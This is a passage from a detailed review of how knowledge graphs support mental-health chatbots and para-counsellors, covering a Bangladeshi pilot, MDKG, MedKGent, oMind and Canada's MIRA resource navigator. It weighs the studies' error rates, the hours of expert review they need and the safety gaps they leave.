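The two conditions may have differed in the model as well. Hasan and colleagues write that the graph system used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its "primary model", with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the "target model" for reasoning over the graph and formulating responses. They also report graph results for all four models under the same settings. Most likely, each model wrote its own replies in both conditions. But if a Gemini model prepared the graph material for the others, those models had help in the graph condition that they didn't have in the document condition. Gemma, the weakest of the four, would have benefited most, and it did show the largest gain. The temperature (0.2) and maximum reply length were the same in both conditions.

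The retrieved material differed. Three passages describe at most three clients in up to 1,500 words, while the graph condition could supply 23 separate items, including 13 interventions, eight of them already identified as effective. It is much easier for a model to suggest a good intervention from such a list than to find one in case notes. The same list in plain sentences might have worked just as well.

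The paper concludes that structured, expert-validated knowledge plays a critical role and that cultural grounding improves counseling. Neither claim follows from this comparison, because the documents came from the same Bangladeshi clients and had been approved by the same psychologists as the graph. The graph condition added the workshop's choices, the format and a longer list of options. No model was tested without reference material, so the benefit of having any local knowledge at all is unknown.

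They also say that the graph mattered more than the choice of model. This holds for the three stronger models, whose ratings were within 0.2 points of each other with documents and rose by 0.4 to 0.7 with the graph. It doesn't hold for Gemma, because replacing Gemma with Llama improved the rating by 1.0 with documents, more than the graph did for any model.

Safety was not one of the five qualities the raters scored, and they weren't asked to look for dangerous advice. When the psychologists reviewed the cases, they looked for points that needed an emergency step, but the graph has no link type for crisis rules, unless some of the nine "requires" links encode them. Oh and colleagues found that retrieving on every message made a chatbot overstep more often, and nobody has checked whether this graph has the same effect.

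### A tool for the helper

All of this evidence is about written drafts. No para-counsellor used the AI tool with a client, and the study did not measure clients' symptoms, safety or recovery. Georgetown University describes a separate study that tracks symptoms among people in Sajida's program, but it tests the counselling, not the AI tool.

Putting a person between the model and the client is a deliberate safeguard. It's also a practical necessity here, because more than half of the 69 clients could not read a chatbot's reply or type an answer. The company mPower, a partner in the project, has a chatbot called MEETA that people who can read and type use directly. It reached 2,000 university students in Dhaka, according to mPower's *MEETA*.

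The para-counsellor is more likely to catch some mistakes than others. She has met the client, so she can drop a suggestion that the client's husband would never allow. She is less likely to notice that a draft has treated mania as ordinary sleeplessness, because she has little clinical training, which is why she was given the tool. The volunteers who use SAGE at the Israeli crisis service are in a similar position.

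Para-counselors' habits in explaining distress can also end up in the graph. Wellcome's *Culturally Aligned Generative AI to Support Para-Counselors*, the funder's page for the project's next stage, warns of oversimplified explanations such as blaming all distress on financial hardship. The pilot's graph was built from para-counselors' notes, and its program looked for up to ten "poverty-related causal chains" per query. If a client is grieving or her husband beats her, this search could draw attention to her debts. The psychologists' review should have caught some such cases, but it can't make up for a search that favors one kind of cause.

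mPower's *Culturally Aligned Generative AI to Support Para-Counselors in Low-Resource Mental Health Settings* reports that the pilot revealed risks of bias in the raw data, which led to a new design that arranges causes in a hierarchy. A 24-month study is planned at ten sites, with about 450 clients, 15 para-counselors, 20 clinicians and cultural experts, and around 100 people with lived experience. It will look at usability, safety, cultural relevance and para-counselors' capacity. The listed outcomes don't include clients' recovery, which would be worth measuring with that many clients.

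### Idioms of distress

An idiom of distress is a way of expressing suffering that people in a culture share and understand. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a chain from economic hardship to sleep loss to "perceived spiritual affliction". A woman who hasn't slept for weeks may say that a spirit is troubling her. A program based only on DSM-5 might classify this as a delusion, while one that agrees with everything users say might confirm that the spirit is real. Based on the chain, a better response would be to ask about her sleep and her money, without disputing or confirming her explanation for now.

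The same words could still be a sign of psychosis, and matching the words alone to a graph can't show whether they are. The para-counsellor would need to find out whether the woman's family and neighbours talk about spirits in the same way, and whether anything else about her has changed.

It's hard to judge how much of this the graph contains, because the paper doesn't count or list the idioms, and none of its nine link types connects an expression to its meaning. Even the spirit example fits awkwardly. "Causes" runs only from a cause to an effect, so the graph would have to store sleep loss as both a cause and an effect. The paper also doesn't specify whether the nodes and replies were in Bangla or English. An English node called "spiritual affliction" would lose the client's own words, which are much of what makes an idiom useful.

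Language models answering people in distress in Bangla have more trouble with cultural fit than with fluency. Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic*, collected 625 Bangla accounts of distress from Facebook posts, a television advice program and student questionnaires. Two licensed psychologists answered 188 of them, and three language models answered the rest, guided by examples of the psychologists' answers. Another model, Grok 4, scored the answers from 1 to 5. The three models averaged 4.2 to 4.5 for clarity of language, compared with 4.8 for the psychologists, and 3.6 to 3.9 for cultural fit, compared with 4.6. The gap in cultural fit was widest on self-destructive thoughts, where the models scored between 3.1 and 3.7 and the psychologists 4.8.

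A language model is a questionable judge of Bangladeshi culture, and the psychologists and the models answered different cases. Still, the result agrees with *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter* (2026), which reports that asking a model to play a role from the user's culture isn't enough to make it culturally sensitive. The model needs another source of cultural knowledge, and there are few in Bangla. Faria and colleagues note that earlier Bangla research mostly focused on detecting depression or suicidal thoughts in posts and rarely dealt with how to reply.

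Their project also shows that psychologists can spend their time writing example answers instead of building a graph. Example answers include tone, tact and local phrasing, which a graph's triples leave out. A graph is better for covering many combinations of problem and remedy and for correcting one of them later. Nobody has compared the two approaches in Bangla with the same experts working the same number of hours.

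### Privacy and professional time

Clients can be recognizable even when their names are removed. The 69 cases include only one rickshaw driver, and someone from his neighborhood might recognize him from his debts and family quarrels. In the document condition, the program can put up to 500 words of one client's story into the prompt for another client, and details could end up in the draft. A graph link from "unpaid loan" to "constant worry" doesn't identify anyone. This privacy advantage may be the best argument for the graph format here, though the paper doesn't make it.

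The notes on the current client are just as sensitive. Gemini and GPT-4.1 normally run on their companies' servers, but an organization can download Llama and Gemma and run them on its own computers. Llama had the best human rating with the graph, at 1.7, so keeping the data in-house doesn't have to make the drafts worse. However, a 70-billion-parameter model requires expensive hardware, which a small charity may not have.

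Hasan and colleagues don't report how many hours the professionals worked. If each record took half an hour, reading all 402 once would take about 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, not counting the workshop and the discussions with the psychiatrist. Psychologists don't spend that time with patients. The effort could still be worthwhile if hundreds of para-counselors used the tool and it improved their work, but no study has tested yet whether it does.

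Better notes would save much of this time. If the next study keeps the same share of cases as the pilot, its 450 clients will yield only about 77 cases. A short form where the para-counsellor records the cause, the effect, the step taken and the outcome should raise that share considerably. Language models can also propose links, so that experts review them instead of writing them.

More training for para-counselors is the obvious alternative use of the money. In October 2026 the government announced plans to extend community mental-health services to 500 upazilas (subdistricts), starting with 20, according to Bangla Mirror's *State minister* (2026). The state minister for health called for two- to three-year courses to train people to counsel in rural areas. Graduates would need the tool less but would be better at spotting its mistakes.

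### Could another country use the graph?

Parts of the graph should be useful in other countries. Debt causes worry in most places, and the link types, the two-stage review and the workshop aren't specific to Bangladesh. Wellcome describes the planned tool as open source and designed to spread to other low- and middle-income countries. Wellcome's *Bridging the Treatment Gap with AI-Enhanced Supervision (BRIDGE-AI)* describes a project in India that is developing AI feedback for non-specialist counselors, who might want some of the same knowledge.

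Anyone adapting the graph for another place would need to replace its idioms, referral options and assumptions about families. People in the Indian state of West Bengal also speak Bangla, but they have different health services and a different majority religion, so advice that suits a Muslim housemaid in Dhaka could be wrong for a Hindu one in Kolkata.

A team elsewhere could begin by having local counselors mark each link as right, wrong or in need of rewording. At a minute per link, 642 links would take one person about 11 hours, far less time than starting from 402 raw records. This would remove links that don't fit, but it wouldn't reveal missing ones, because a reviewer who reads only the Bangladeshi links may never think of a local expression that isn't there. To find those, the team would need its own case notes and workshop.

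The countries that could benefit most from this are the least able to afford it. According to the Pan American Health Organization's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions*, low-income countries spend as little as $0.04 per person on mental health, while high-income countries spend up to $65. Foreign grants can pay for a first version, as Wellcome is doing in Bangladesh, but the referral contacts will keep going out of date long after the grant ends.

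## MDKG and other graphs that language models help to build

In Bangladesh, professionals went through 402 sets of case notes to produce a graph with a few hundred links. A language model can read research papers much faster than a psychologist can and list every link it finds. That could ease the shortage of experts if checking the links takes less work than writing them.

The Mental Disorders Knowledge Graph (MDKG) has over ten million links, nearly a million of which are in no earlier resource. In *Large language model powered knowledge graph construction for mental health exploration*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) built it by using language models to combine findings from biomedical papers with existing human-curated databases. These are much better sources than Reddit, which supplied HEAL's facts.

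MDKG also records the circumstances in which a link holds, such as the group of people it applies to and their other clinical features. A search that finds the link between antidepressants and depression could then also return the warning about bipolar disorder.

Gao and colleagues report that this context lets experts evaluate links in up to 70% less time, presumably because they don't have to open the paper to see whom a finding applies to. Suppose a link takes one minute to check without the context and 18 seconds with it:

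| Links to check | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 million | 167,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
| The million new ones | 16,700 hours | 5,000 hours |
| A psychiatric selection of 4,621 | 77 hours | 23 hours |

Even at the faster rate, one person working full time would need about 28 years to check the whole graph. The last row uses the size of the graph that Liu and colleagues extracted from PrimeKG for their quiz. A small team could check that many links in a week.

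The new links need checking the most, because no existing database can confirm them. Some may be real discoveries and others misreadings, but they look the same in the graph.

The paper's abstract gives the time saved but no error rate. In its main test, adding MDKG to data from UK Biobank, a long-running study of about half a million volunteers, improved predictions of several mental disorders. So the graph contains useful patterns, but a statistical model can still predict well with many false links if the true ones outweigh them. When a chatbot repeats a false link to a person in distress, the true links elsewhere in the graph don't offset the error.

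### From an abstract to a link

In *MedKGent*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe each step of building a similar graph for medicine in general. They started with ten million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical research.

In the first step, extraction, a program marks the names of diseases, chemicals, genes and three other kinds of entity in an abstract. Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, then classifies how pairs of these entities are related, using 12 labels such as "treat" and "cause".

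Normalization assigns a single identifier to different names for the same thing. For example, it maps "ANP", "atrial NP" and "NPPA" to one gene. Without this step, a graph might store some facts about a drug under its brand name and others under its generic name, and a search for either name would miss the facts stored under the other.

To check a triple, the system has the model read the same abstract several times. The triple's confidence is the share of readings that produced it, and the system discards anything below 0.6. Each surviving triple keeps a link to its source and a date. When another abstract produces the same triple, the confidence goes up. In the paper's example, scores of 0.7 and 0.9 combine to 0.97, which fits the formula

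$$c = 1 - (1 - c_1)(1 - c_2)$$

This makes sense if errors in the two readings are independent, but the same model does both. If it misreads a common phrase in three abstracts with a confidence of 0.6 each time, the false link gets a combined score of 0.94. The score measures how consistently the model extracts a link, not whether the link is correct.

The system also keeps only one relation between any two things. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can relieve anxiety, but stopping them suddenly can cause it. A graph built this way has to drop one of those facts, but a chatbot would need both.

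Newer models extract facts well. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, gave seven models 17 papers on children's mental well-being, with no examples and no list of permitted relations. After extracting triples, the models split compound nodes into parts and added broader concepts. "Infant television viewing at 12 months of age", for instance, also got a link to "infant media exposure". Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the extracted triples for accuracy from 0 to 5. The last two columns describe the finished graphs, which the team measured on a subset of the papers:

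| Model | Accuracy of extraction | Links | Nodes in the largest connected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.83 | 8,947 | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.64 | 13,789 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.59 | 7,879 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 4.41 | 9,204 | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.98 | 17,044 | 67% |

GPT-5.4 was the most accurate, but its graph is in thousands of small pieces, so a chatbot that starts at one node and follows the links would rarely reach many others. Llama's graph is well connected, though some of the connections are probably spurious. A chatbot would therefore get quite different knowledge from the same papers depending on which model built the graph.

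To check GPT-4.1's scores, five experts rated 249 of the triples, and the model's score matched theirs exactly 81% of the time. GPT-4.1 alone scored the rest. Chen and colleagues still consider expert verification essential and warn that models tend to oversimplify findings that hold only under certain conditions.

Extraction can also create work for experts. Before the later steps, GPT-5.4 extracted 6,601 links from at most 17 papers. Checking them at a minute each would take 110 hours, while a psychologist could read all 17 papers in 34 hours, at two hours each. Many of the links come from background sentences that no chatbot needs. Chen and colleagues suggest teaching models to extract only the main findings, which might save experts more time than another small gain in accuracy.

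### How 14% becomes 416,000 false links

Two experts with training in both medicine and computer science checked 2,767 of MedKGent's triples against the abstracts. Each rated more than 86% as correct or likely correct, so up to 14% were wrong. The finished graph has 2,971,384 links. If the same rate applies,

$$0.14 \times 2{,}971{,}384 \approx 416{,}000$$

of them are false. The sample is large enough that chance adds only about 1.3 percentage points either way, for a range of roughly 377,000 to 455,000.

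The error rate of the finished graph is much less certain, because the experts' sample came from the 8.9 million triples that the system had extracted before it combined duplicates. True facts tend to recur in many papers, so many copies merge into one link, while errors are probably more scattered. In the extreme case where no two errors were alike and the system removed none of them, all 1.25 million would remain and make up 42% of the finished graph. The real share is probably well below that, but it could easily be above 14%.

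Small error rates add up when a chatbot uses several links at once. If 14% of the graph's triples are false and the chatbot retrieves five, the chance that at least one is false is 53%. If it follows a path of three links, such as the one from job loss to a fixed rising time in the six-node example, the chance that all three are true is only 64%.

Most of MedKGent's nodes are genes and chemicals, so most of its errors would never reach a person in distress. This focus also makes the graph of little use for emotional support, and it has no node type for a stressor or a coping step.

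Another model can remove some of the errors. When Zhang and colleagues compared the ratings of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 with the experts', precision and recall were both about 95%. They used the models only to measure quality on a sample. Filtering the whole graph with the same accuracy would cut the false links from 416,000 to about 128,000, but it would also delete about 128,000 true ones.

A graph with this many errors can still help on average. Five language models answered questions from seven medical tests better with MedKGent's graph than without retrieval or with an older automatically built graph. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, which are now very old. The graph may also have made some answers worse, even though the average improved.

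In a graph the size of MDKG, each percentage point of error would mean 100,000 false links.

### A graph of meta-analyses

One way to get better facts into a graph is to build it from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies and so usually reach more reliable conclusions than a single study. In *Knowledge Graphs Based on Meta-Analysis Papers Improve the Quality of Case Formulation*, Yokotani, Jikihara and Koiwa (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet build a graph from the titles and abstracts of 1,544 meta-analyses, mostly about parenting and mental health.

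They used the graph for case formulation, in which a therapist writes an account of what is causing and maintaining a client's difficulties. In earlier research, writing one took an average of 52 minutes. A psychologist wrote 25 vignettes based on Japanese parenting blogs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote four formulations for each vignette, with and without the graph and with and without a prompt to personalize the text. A second psychologist wrote one formulation for each vignette, and a third scored all 125 formulations from 1 to 7 without knowing who had written them.

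| Group | Correctness | Completeness | Feasibility | Consistency | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.76 | 5.36 | 885 |
| Personalization prompt | 5.16 | 5.28 | 5.32 | 5.72 | 1,002 |
| Graph | 5.96 | 6.12 | 5.48 | 5.64 | 1,040 |
| Graph and prompt | 6.00 | 5.92 | 5.56 | 5.80 | 1,219 |
| Human expert | 5.12 | 4.32 | 5.12 | 6.20 | 542 |

The graph raised correctness by 1.4 points and completeness by 1.5, far more than chance would explain. The personalization prompt added no research but produced nearly half of the gain in completeness, so the rater may have partly rewarded fuller writing.

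The graph's lead over the human expert is less impressive. The expert expected clients to read the formulations and deliberately left out whatever might overwhelm them, which lowers a completeness score but may be better care. The rater could also have recognized the human texts, which were about half as long as the others. Because the comparison used one writer and one rater, we can't tell how other psychologists would have done.

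The expert's restraint matters in one vignette about an exhausted mother who had told child protection services that she had thought about killing her disabled son. They had taken him into care. The formulation that used the graph, addressed to her, cited research linking parents' stress, anxiety and depression to the child's condition. This may well be accurate, but she already blamed herself. The human expert cited no research and described her admission as an important call for help. A professional has to decide whether this mother should hear the graph's finding now.

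The formulation also turned an association into a cause. The paper's example of a triple is "parent distress, associated with, child distress", which doesn't specify whether either causes the other or something else causes both. The formulation said that parents' stress "can also impact" the child. Careful extraction can't prevent a model from making this error when it writes.

One psychologist judged that the findings the search returned were appropriate, but the paper doesn't report that a psychologist checked the graph's 2,348 links. The program kept only findings with a similarity score above 0.9, a threshold that Yokotani and colleagues based partly on the MDKG paper. The graph has 7,740 nodes, and 2,348 links can connect at most 4,696 of them, so at least 39% of the nodes have no links. A professional could check all the links in about 39 hours, at a minute each. Yokotani and colleagues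 instead recommend that professionals review the finished formulations, but this review has to be repeated for each new client.

### Diagrams of one person's beliefs

A graph can also describe a single person. In cognitive behavioral therapy, a cognitive conceptualization diagram shows how someone's history led to their beliefs about themselves, and how those beliefs affect their thoughts, feelings and behavior. A chatbot with such a diagram could respond to the belief behind a message as well as the message itself. Therapists normally develop the diagram over several sessions.

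Pinna, Massa and colleagues at the University of Cagliari automated the first draft of the diagram in *A Retrieval-Augmented LLM Pipeline for Generating Cognitive Conceptualization Knowledge Graphs* (2026). Their program takes a short description of a patient and finds the most similar of 2,022 therapy transcripts. GPT-4o then writes a psychological report, drawing typical patterns of thought from the transcript but facts only from the description. It then fills in the diagram, and two smaller models choose the patient's core beliefs from a standard list of 19.

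Professional knowledge enters through the graph's design, which takes its types of links from a leading textbook on the therapy. GPT-4o therefore doesn't have to generate the rules for how a belief relates to a thought. It fills in what this patient believes and thinks.

The team compared 99 generated diagrams with ones that experts had written for the same fictional patients. They measured how similar the texts were, with 1 as the maximum, and had OpenAI's o1 model rate the quality:

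| Transcript given to the model | Similarity to experts' diagrams | Rated "good" by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar patient | 0.52 | 50 of 99 |
| Random patient | 0.52 | 23 of 99 |
| Least similar patient | 0.44 | 0 of 99 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 of 99 |

A random transcript worked as well as the most similar one on the first measure but much worse on the second. As with KEMI, a retrieved case may help partly by showing the model what such material looks like. The detailed prompt mattered more than the transcript, since similarity was only 0.42 with a basic prompt and the most similar transcript.

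The program did worst on core beliefs. It chose exactly the right combination of three broad categories (helpless, unlovable and worthless) for 51% of the diagrams, but it never matched the experts' full selection from the 19 specific beliefs. If the program leaves out one of these, "I don't deserve to live", a chatbot that relies on the diagram could miss a warning sign. If the program adds it wrongly, the chatbot could treat an unhappy person as suicidal.

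Pinna and colleagues acknowledge that no clinician rated the generated diagrams. They say that a clinician should treat each one as a first hypothesis and remain responsible for the final version. The client has to check it too, since only they can confirm what they believe about themselves. This seems a sensible use of automation if correcting a draft is quicker than making one from scratch, but the team didn't measure the time.

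### oMind: adding old knowledge to new models

A team can also reuse an existing graph instead of building one. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine maintains, combines terms and relations from many medical vocabularies. *OMind* (Racha, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used it to produce training material for small language models.

The process starts with existing mental-health questions and their correct answers. For each question, a program retrieves ten triples from UMLS and ten passages from reference books. GPT-4o-mini discards the irrelevant ones, rewrites the rest as sentences and uses them to explain the correct answer. A smaller model then compares each sentence of the explanation with the closest piece of retrieved knowledge and removes the sentence if they clearly contradict each other. If it removes more than two sentences, GPT-4o-mini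 writes the explanation again.

This check catches contradictions but not unsupported statements. Racha and colleagues allow GPT-4o-mini to fill gaps from its training, and an invented detail passes as long as nothing retrieved contradicts it.

The process contributed to about 164,000 training examples, which the team used to train three models. They also tested the original models with and without retrieval. These are the average scores on five sets of multiple-choice questions:

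| Model | No retrieval | With UMLS triples | With book passages | After oMind training, no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.3 | 76.3 | 67.1 | 63.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.7 | 67.7 | 63.4 | 67.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.3 | 66.9 | 61.9 | 70.9 |

All three models performed better with UMLS triples than with book passages, and the same was true when they classified posts by disorder or cause. This is encouraging for graphs, but the triples and the books contained different information, so the format may not explain the better performance.

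Training Mistral on the material helped no more than having it look up the triples, which are also easier to correct later. Llama got much worse with training, and it also became worse at conversation. In a test of multi-turn replies, its coverage of the points a good answer should include fell from 64% to 56%, while Qwen's rose from 60% to 73%.

Four psychology experts reviewed those points and rejected unsuitable test conversations, leaving 961 of about 1,000. Two annotators also compared 100 of oMind's explanations with ones that GPT had written without the retrieved knowledge. One preferred oMind's for factual richness in 67% of cases and the other in 58%, but they disagreed about which were clearer. The paper reports no expert review of the 164,000 training examples. Reviewing them all would take about 2,700 hours at a minute each.

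### Can a model correct a model?

All of these projects use a language model to prepare knowledge that is supposed to make language models more reliable. If the model that helps build the graph hallucinates a fact, the graph stores it with a source attached, and the model that later uses the graph may give that fact more weight than its own training.

Using language models to build graphs that ground language models is less circular than it sounds, because reading a fact is easier than remembering it. In one part of their quiz, Liu and colleagues gave models no text and asked whether individual triples were true. The five GPT models were right 62% to 64% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. When given the abstract, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 agreed with Zhang's experts on the great majority of triples. The tests differ in other ways, and Liu's answer key may contain errors, but a model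 that can't recall whether a drug treats a disorder may still be able to find the answer in a paper that reports it.

Links to source papers help for the same reason. A reviewer who doubts a triple in MedKGent can check it against the paper's abstract. But somebody has to do so, and the link doesn't show what the model left out, such as that a study included only adults. It also doesn't show whether the paper itself was right.

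When experts check a random sample of links, they can fairly estimate how many links in the graph are wrong, but they don't find most of them and are especially likely to miss rare, dangerous errors. If one link in 10,000 presented a harmful step as a treatment, a graph the size of MedKGent's would contain about 297 such links, but a random sample of 2,767 would have a 76% chance of including none.

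Models can also miss the same errors. In Yokotani's study, one version of Claude built the graph and another wrote from it. Pinna's team had one OpenAI model judge the work of another. *An evidence-weighted knowledge framework with path-aware reasoning for personalized lifestyle management* (2026), a study of advice for people with chronic diseases, has a better design. DeepSeek V3.2 extracted the facts and GPT-5.2 checked them. Both then answered questions from the graph, as did two models that had no part in building it. If the graph helps those two models as much as the two that built it, the benefit doesn't depend on a model having helped build the graph. Three experts also annotated 619 triples from 200 abstracts by hand, which provided an independent standard for judging the extraction.

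For a support chatbot, it is probably safest to let models search widely and have professionals approve everything the chatbot may use. Full review is realistic only if the final graph is small, like MentalKG, the diagnostic graph behind *MENTALBENCH*. With a bigger graph, a team could fully review just the riskiest part. The psychiatric part of PrimeKG, for example, has 844 links between drugs and diseases, which one psychiatrist could check in about 14 hours at a minute each. The team could then check a sample of the links between diseases and genes, or leave them out.

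## MIRA and the work of keeping curated knowledge complete and current

A graph starts going out of date as soon as experts finish checking it. Clinics close, crisis lines change their numbers, and people ask about problems that nobody thought to include. Most of the graphs described so far are research prototypes, so their makers have hardly had to deal with this.

MIRA (Mental Health Intelligent Information Resource Assistant) is a Canadian chatbot that directs people to websites, services and phone lines. It doesn't diagnose anyone or recommend treatment. The Mood Disorders Society of Canada, a patient-led nonprofit, and the University of Alberta launched it in May 2022 for health workers and their families in two provinces, and later opened it to all Canadians.

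### Who decides what MIRA recommends

MIRA recommends only resources in its own library. *Developing, Implementing, and Evaluating an Artificial Intelligence–Guided Mental Health Resource Navigation Chatbot* (Noble, Zamani and colleagues, 2022) describes a process for reviewing them that is modeled on academic peer review. Volunteers enter each resource with up to 25 details about it, according to Zamani's thesis, *Developing a Mental Health Virtual Assistance (Chatbot) for Healthcare Workers* (2022). An editor then assigns the resource to at least two members of a 30-person committee, who score its readability, accessibility and quality. A third member breaks ties.

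The committee includes psychiatry experts, health workers, computing scientists and people who have lived with mental illness. This mix suits the task because someone who has tried to use a service may notice problems that a psychiatrist would miss.

The first 750 approved resources took just over 1,600 reviews. At two reviews each, that leaves only about 100 for ties and rejections, so the committee seems to have rejected few submissions. That may reflect good submissions rather than lax reviewing, because the volunteers started from lists that governments and the Mood Disorders Society had already published.

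After approval, a program monitors each resource for changes and alerts the editors. The team then evaluates the resource again, according to the Mood Disorders Society of Canada's *MIRA*. Presumably it removes those that fail, but neither account gives the rules for removal or the number removed. It's also unclear whether MIRA keeps recommending a changed page before the team reviews it. Hiding the page until then would be safer, but even a corrected typo could temporarily hide a good service.

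### How MIRA searches its graph

In *Mental Health Resource Retrieval using Semantic Similarity and Knowledge Graphs*, Prakash, Gharaat and colleagues describe a library of more than 1,500 resources and a graph that psychiatry experts and other team members built by hand. The graph's nodes are topics, which also tag the resources. Most links connect a topic to a broader one, such as cognitive behavioral therapy to psychological treatment, or mark two terms as synonyms.

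The graph therefore contains no claims about what causes or relieves distress. The medical claims are in the resources themselves. A wrong link in this graph would more likely produce an irrelevant suggestion than the dangerous advice that could result from a wrong link in a graph of treatments.

Suppose a user asks for grief counseling in Vancouver. A program picks out the terms "grief counseling" and "Vancouver" and matches them to tags. It then looks up the broader tags in the graph and collects every resource that has any of these tags.

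To rank the resources, the program gives each one seven scores, one for each category of tag. The scores depend on how prominent the tag's words are in the resource's text. The program describes the user's request with seven numbers too, and computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{7} q_k r_k$$

where $q_k$ is the request's number for category $k$ and $r_k$ is the resource's. Synonyms count in full, but a match through a broader tag usually counts for only 85%. For example, a resource on cognitive behavioral therapy with a relevance of 0.80 would narrowly beat a general page on psychological treatment with a relevance of 0.90, because $0.85 \times 0.90 = 0.765$.

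MIRA gives a small bonus to resources from "preferred organizations." Prakash and colleagues don't name these organizations. They should, because the Mood Disorders Society runs programs that MIRA can recommend.

Broader tags help when the library has no exact match, but they can also hide a gap. If the library has nothing on grief after a suicide, the user may get general pages on grief without learning that MIRA found nothing closer. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that such results can seem irrelevant, especially if nobody tells the user that the search was broadened.

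### Does MIRA find the right resources?

The team tested the search on 50 requests. Experts chose three highly relevant resources for each request, and the search passed if at least one appeared in its top five results.

| Search method | Requests passed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching (TF-IDF) | 23 of 50 | 0.1 seconds |
| BERT, an older language model | 35 of 50 | 7 seconds |
| MIRA | 41 of 50 | 1 second |

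MIRA passed six more requests than BERT, which could be due to chance. Its lead over plain word matching is too large to be chance. But MIRA's search combines the graph with experts' tags and several ways of matching text, and the team didn't test it without the graph, so the tags alone might explain most of the improvement.

The results also describe an older version of MIRA. The team rebuilt the chatbot around a large language model in 2025, according to the Mood Disorders Society of Canada's *Introduction to MIRA 2026* (2026). The new version bases its replies on approved resources, but the introduction doesn't mention the knowledge graph, so it's unclear whether the search still uses the graph.

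There is less evidence from users. Noble and colleagues planned to survey users right after a conversation and again a day later. They would count MIRA as successful if more than half said that its suggestions were appropriate and that they had followed up on them. This is a good measure because even a perfect list of services doesn't help someone who never contacts them.

eMHIC's *MIRA the Mental Health Virtual Assistant*, a profile on the site of an international digital mental-health network, gives an 83% approval rating for MIRA but not the number of people who rated it. The profile still lists rigorous user studies as a longer-term aim.

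Desnoyers, Greenshaw and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementing Digital Navigational Tools in the Mental Healthcare System* that MIRA had about 20 users a day in May 2026. That month, it exchanged roughly 1,400 messages and retrieved about 8,000 resources, or nearly six per message. If it showed users all of them, an overwhelmed person would have had many to sort through.

### Crisis numbers and pages that don't change

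A program that watches for changes can detect a broken link or a rewritten page, but not a page that should have changed and didn't. For example, a clinic may stop taking new patients without updating its website, or a leaflet may still recommend something that a newer guideline advises against. Somebody has to phone the clinic or read the guideline to find these errors.

When MIRA launched, its script gave people who mentioned suicidal thoughts the contact details of Crisis Services Canada. Nineteen months later, Canada introduced a new national crisis number, as the Government of Canada announced in *9-8-8* (2023). Monitoring the library wouldn't necessarily catch an old number in the chatbot's own script. Nothing suggests that MIRA missed this change, but RAND researchers found that ChatGPT consistently gave Americans an outdated hotline number instead of 988, according to PsyPost's *AI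 chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*.

Replacing one number everywhere wouldn't have been quite right in Canada either. Quebec kept its own line, 1-866-APPELLE, according to suicide.ca's *Canada implements 988 as new federal suicide prevention phone line*. A graph can store each number with the region it serves and the date someone last tested it. The chatbot also needs a number for people who don't say where they are. It can give them 9-8-8, since callers in Quebec may be connected to the provincial service.

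MIRA now also uses data from ConnexOntario, which lists services in Ontario. Sharing a directory is probably the easiest way to keep local listings current, because one organization can check each entry for every chatbot that uses it, though an error in the directory would also reach all of those chatbots.

### Finding what the library lacks

Upkeep also means adding topics that were never covered. In *Mind the Gap*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for missing topics in 387 articles from mindline.sg, Singapore's national mental-health website, by comparing them with questions from 1,223 anonymous posts on a forum where people can ask a therapist for help. They studied a collection of articles rather than a graph, but the same method could find topics for which a graph has too few nodes.

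The team started with a list of 46 concerns that clinicians use to classify clients' problems. With a therapist's input, they split each concern into eight subtopics. GPT-4o then assigned each article and 978 of the posts to one of the 368 subtopics. The team kept the remaining posts for testing.

For each subtopic $t$, they computed a coverage gap:

$$\text{Gap}(t) = \frac{\log(1+f_t)}{\max_w \log(1+f_w)} \left[\log\frac{D+1}{d_t+1}\right]^{1.5}$$

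Here $f_t$ is the number of posts on the subtopic, $d_t$ is the number of articles on it, and $D$ is the total number of articles. The first factor is larger for subtopics that people often ask about, and the second is larger for those with few articles. If the most popular subtopic had 50 posts, three invented subtopics would score as follows:

| Posts | Articles | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 11.3 |
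| 20 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.1 |

In the last row, a subtopic with two posts and no articles ranks below one that already has ten. That is reasonable for exam stress but not for a rare emergency, such as a parent who is afraid of harming their baby. The formula does not account for danger, so a team should list the emergencies its library must cover and check those separately.

Because an existing article may not be useful, the team also used GPT-4o-mini to score how relevant and practical each article was for posts on the same subtopic. They gave this usefulness gap the same weight as the coverage gap. The combined gap was largest for self-critical thoughts and low self-worth, followed by broken trust in relationships and fear of illness.

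### How many new articles does it take?

To test the ranking, the team had GPT-4o-mini write 7,424 articles based on the titles and headings of articles on other mental-health websites, and combined them with 216 real ones from Britain's National Health Service. They then expanded the library in two ways. Targeted expansion gave each subtopic new articles in proportion to its gap, while random expansion picked articles from the whole pool.

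GPT-4o-mini judged the three articles that each search returned for the test posts. The table shows how many additions the library needed to reach about 95% of the score it got with all 7,640:

| Search method | Targeted additions | Random additions |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the post with whole articles | 1,230 | 2,954 |
| Compare with sections, then have a model rerank the results | 288 | 1,560 |
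| Compare with whole articles, then rerank | 288 | 1,230 |
| Rewrite the post, then search and rerank | 162 | 898 |

With the best search method, adding 162 targeted articles helped as much as adding 898 random ones. These numbers are approximate because the team tested only ten library sizes. The next smaller size had 50 additions, so the number of targeted articles actually needed could be anywhere from 51 to 162.

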